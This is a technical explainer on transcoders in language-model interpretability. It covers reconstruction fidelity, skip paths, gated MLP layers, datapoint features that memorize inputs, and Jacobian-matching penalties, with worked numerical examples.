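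Normalization also has to stay fixed. It divides the residual stream by σ, a measure of the stream's size, so the true contribution is zⱼ (dⱼ · e′)/σ. The slope between two latents therefore differs between texts with different values of σ, though the ratios between the slopes into one latent stay the same. Removing a latent also changes σ, and with it the contributions of all the others. Hanna and Ameisen state that their direct effects are exact given the model's attention patterns and normalization divisors.

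To trace a particular text, they also add an error term to each transcoder's output, equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's on that text. The combined model then matches the original exactly on that text, but it would match with any transcoder, even one that always output zero. The error terms stay constant when researchers change a latent, but the part of the MLP's output that they replace might change. As with the detached Jacobian of gated layers, reproducing the output at one input does not show that the model would respond correctly to a change.

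### How closely a transcoder reproduces the layer

Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much worse GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B predict text when a transcoder replaces an MLP without error terms, using 3.2 million tokens. At equal sparsity, transcoders raised the loss no more than SAEs that reconstructed the MLP's output, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. Even equal scores are a good result for the transcoder, because it has to compute the MLP's output from the layer's input, while the SAE receives the output it has to reproduce. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

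Replacing a single MLP layer with a transcoder can change a model's loss very little. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), a transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small changed the loss by 0.0035, or about 0.35 percent in perplexity. Replacing one layer is a lenient test, since Balogh found that replacing one MLP layer of GPT-2 Large with a single linear map had about the same effect.

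Replacing every layer at once is harder, since later transcoders receive inputs that earlier ones have distorted. *DifFRACT* (2026) swapped all 32 of its transcoders into FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, without error terms. Over 512 prompts, the altered model produced images qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical. That supports using the transcoders to study what the model generates, but many computations could produce similar images.

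The loss of performance was clearer on a narrower task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should predict a two-digit number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable latents of a layer 10 transcoder and compared them with the same number of the MLP's own units. With fewer than 24 of each, the latents performed better than the units. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, because it raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original model.

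These tests don't compare the learned latents with the mechanism inside the layer, because nobody knows the right latents for an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active unit. A transcoder reached 3.8 times lower reconstruction error than an SAE on the MLP's output, and its learned directions had a 52.6 percent higher average cosine similarity to the true ones. Transcoders can therefore recover a sparse mechanism better than SAEs when one exists. But the test model was built with the form that a transcoder assumes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary MLP layers have that form.

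### Adding a linear path

If part of an MLP layer is linear, a transcoder has to spend latents on imitating it. Even the function y = x takes two ReLU latents, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path:

TC(x) = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b + W_skip x

A skip transcoder's Jacobian is W_skip plus the usual sum over active latents. W_skip is the same for every input, so only the sum varies. The connections between latents in different layers still have fixed weights. An earlier latent can also affect a later one through the skip path of a layer in between, with weight e′ᵀ W_skip d, where d is the earlier latent's decoder direction and e′ is the later latent's encoder direction. As before, these weights are constant only when normalization is held fixed.

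McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained versions with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target of 10 or 100 active latents per token, each with and without a skip path. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average output. At equal sparsity, the skip path lowered this fraction for both ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. They plot the improvement but do not state its size for each model.

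They also traced one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", through the 1-billion-parameter model. With skip paths, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence on the output, which made the diagram smaller. However, the diagram shows influence inside the replacement model.

The gain from adding a skip path to a transcoder can be very different from the share of the MLP's output variance that a linear map explains. Suppose the best linear map explains 60 percent of the variance, a transcoder without a skip path explains 85 percent, and one with it explains 88 percent. The skip path adds only 3 points because the latents already approximated most of the linear part. With fewer latents allowed, the gain for the same layer could be much larger. The skip path also adds parameters that the sparsity count doesn't include. For a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, W_skip has 589,824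 entries, all used on every token.

Even the 60 percent would not show that the layer's Jacobian is nearly constant. For a single ReLU unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution, the best linear fit to the output has a slope of one half and explains about 73 percent of the variance. But the unit's actual slope is always 0 or 1, so the fitted slope is wrong at every input, as it was for the steep ripple.

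### Transcoders on gated layers

A gated layer should be harder for a transcoder to imitate. One ReLU latent can match a plain ReLU unit exactly, but it can only approximate the curved output of a gated unit. If a ReGLU unit's gate input and value both equal a positive number p, its output is p². A single ReLU latent that is correct at p = 1 and p = 3 gives 5 at p = 2, where the true output is 4. Reducing the error takes more latents, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

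*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) gave the first direct sign of a problem. On Gemma 2 2B, which has gated layers, transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP's output did at equal sparsity, the reverse of the earlier result on GPT-2 small. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that JSAEs would work on gated models pointed to evidence of this kind. But the Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small experiments differ in much more than the gate.

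| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
| MLP layers | plain GELU | gated GELU |
| Latents | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | sum of activations | number of active latents |
| Transcoder training | learning rate tuned on transcoders | SAE recipe with two changes |
| Smaller rise in loss | transcoders, or equal | SAEs |

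Lieberum and colleagues give four possible explanations. The first is that transcoders do not scale to larger or more modern models as well as SAEs do, and gating is only one example they list under it. The other three are that JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, that other training details may favour SAEs, and that one of the two implementations may contain an error. The table gives reason for a related concern, because the first experiment used a learning rate chosen to suit transcoders, while the second trained its transcoders with a recipe for SAEs.

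Size alone seems a less likely cause. The advantage of transcoders appeared to grow with size among the plain models, and Gemma 2 2B is not much larger than the largest plain model. This is weak evidence because there are only three plain models.

Later work shows that transcoders can be used on gated models. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoder latents came from Qwen-3, which uses SwiGLU, and changing them altered the model's predictions as expected. *Gemma Scope 2* covers only gated models, so it cannot show whether transcoders would do better on ungated ones. To isolate the gate's effect, researchers could train two small models that differ only in whether their MLP layers are gated, then train transcoders and SAEs on both, tuning each method separately. Neither of the *Gemma Scope* papers includes such a test.

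### A transcoder that memorizes

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output and still get the mechanism wrong. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), from Anthropic, gives a simple constructed example. Olah asks readers to treat the results like early experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The layer to be imitated takes the absolute value of each input entry, which two ReLU units per entry do exactly:

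yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, most entries are zero and the rest lie between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learns almost exactly the units of the original layer. Olah then repeated one input many times. This input, p, has 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. With p making up about 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a new latent that adds

p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

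to the output, where λ and b are positive numbers. The latent recognizes p and writes p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The original layer treats p like any other input, so nothing in it corresponds to this latent.

The sparsity penalty favors the memorized solution because the datapoint feature handles p with one active latent, while the correct solution takes three, one for each nonzero entry. In Olah's experiments, the ordinary latents for those entries shifted so that they stayed off at p. How strongly datapoint features formed depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

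If we set λ = 1 and b = 2, the latent reproduces p exactly but responds wrongly to changes in it.

| First three entries of x | True output | Output of the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

Lowering the first entry slightly should change only the first output, but here it changes all three. Lowering it to zero turns the latent off, and the ordinary latents would again have to produce the whole output. The latent's encoder and decoder are fixed, so a diagram built from them would show a permanent connection from the first input to the second output, even though the layer has no such connection.

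Real language models memorize some passages, and a datapoint feature is correct if the model has one too. Olah also expects transcoders to have limited freedom, since each has to match the true output of its layer after a single nonlinear step, but the toy model shows that this limit is not always enough.

### Training the slopes to match

The error is invisible in the output at p, but it is plain in the Jacobian. For the first three entries, the true Jacobian at p is the identity matrix, while the datapoint feature with λ = 1 gives a matrix of nine ones. Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

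‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In this example, the reconstruction error at p is zero, but the penalty is 6, one for each wrong off-diagonal entry.

Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would take a great deal of compute. Olah's method takes less. It draws a random vector v and penalizes the squared length of (J_MLP − J_TC)v. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, this equals the full penalty on average. In the toy model, the extra term removed the datapoint feature, but the latents for the three affected entries remained slightly rotated away from the correct ones.

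A transcoder could satisfy this penalty without learning the right mechanism. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep slope while it is barely active. At x = 1, for example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 and an activation of only 0.01. Such a latent could correct the Jacobian while adding little to a sparsity penalty on the sum of activations. Olah instead used a sparsity penalty based on tanh, which comes closer to counting active latents and significantly reduces this problem.

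He also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable. Models are thought to store more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units and letting each unit serve several features. When a feature spread over ten units is active, the Jacobian might have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for other features those units help represent. Matching the nine weak directions would require latents that describe features absent from the current input.

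### Comparing the Jacobians of a gated model

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare Jacobians on Gemma 3, a gated model. Their subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", meaning that each of those features corresponds to a single unit of the original MLP. For features without such a match, they compute the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's true Jacobian on the same token and take the cosine similarity between their entries. They make the same comparison for a simpler replacement, which keeps only as many of the original MLP's units as the transcoder has active features.

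Even a perfect transcoder cannot reach a score of 1, and the method accounts for this. With k active latents, the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most k, so its score cannot exceed that of the best rank-k approximation to the MLP's Jacobian. If a layer with 768 inputs and outputs responded equally strongly in all directions, 100 active latents could reach a score of at most √(100/768), or about 0.36. If 100 directions carried 90 percent of the squared strength, the limit would be about 0.95. A skip path removes this limit because W_skip can have full rank.

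A few strong directions can also produce a high similarity. If two Jacobians share a part of norm 10 and each has an unrelated part of norm 3, their cosine similarity is about 0.92. Shabalin and Piotrowski encountered a version of this problem in many layers, where fewer than ten units or latents aligned with the scaling weights of the normalization step after the MLP and dominated the score. They therefore compare the Jacobians before this scaling, dividing each transcoder decoder direction by the scaling weights.
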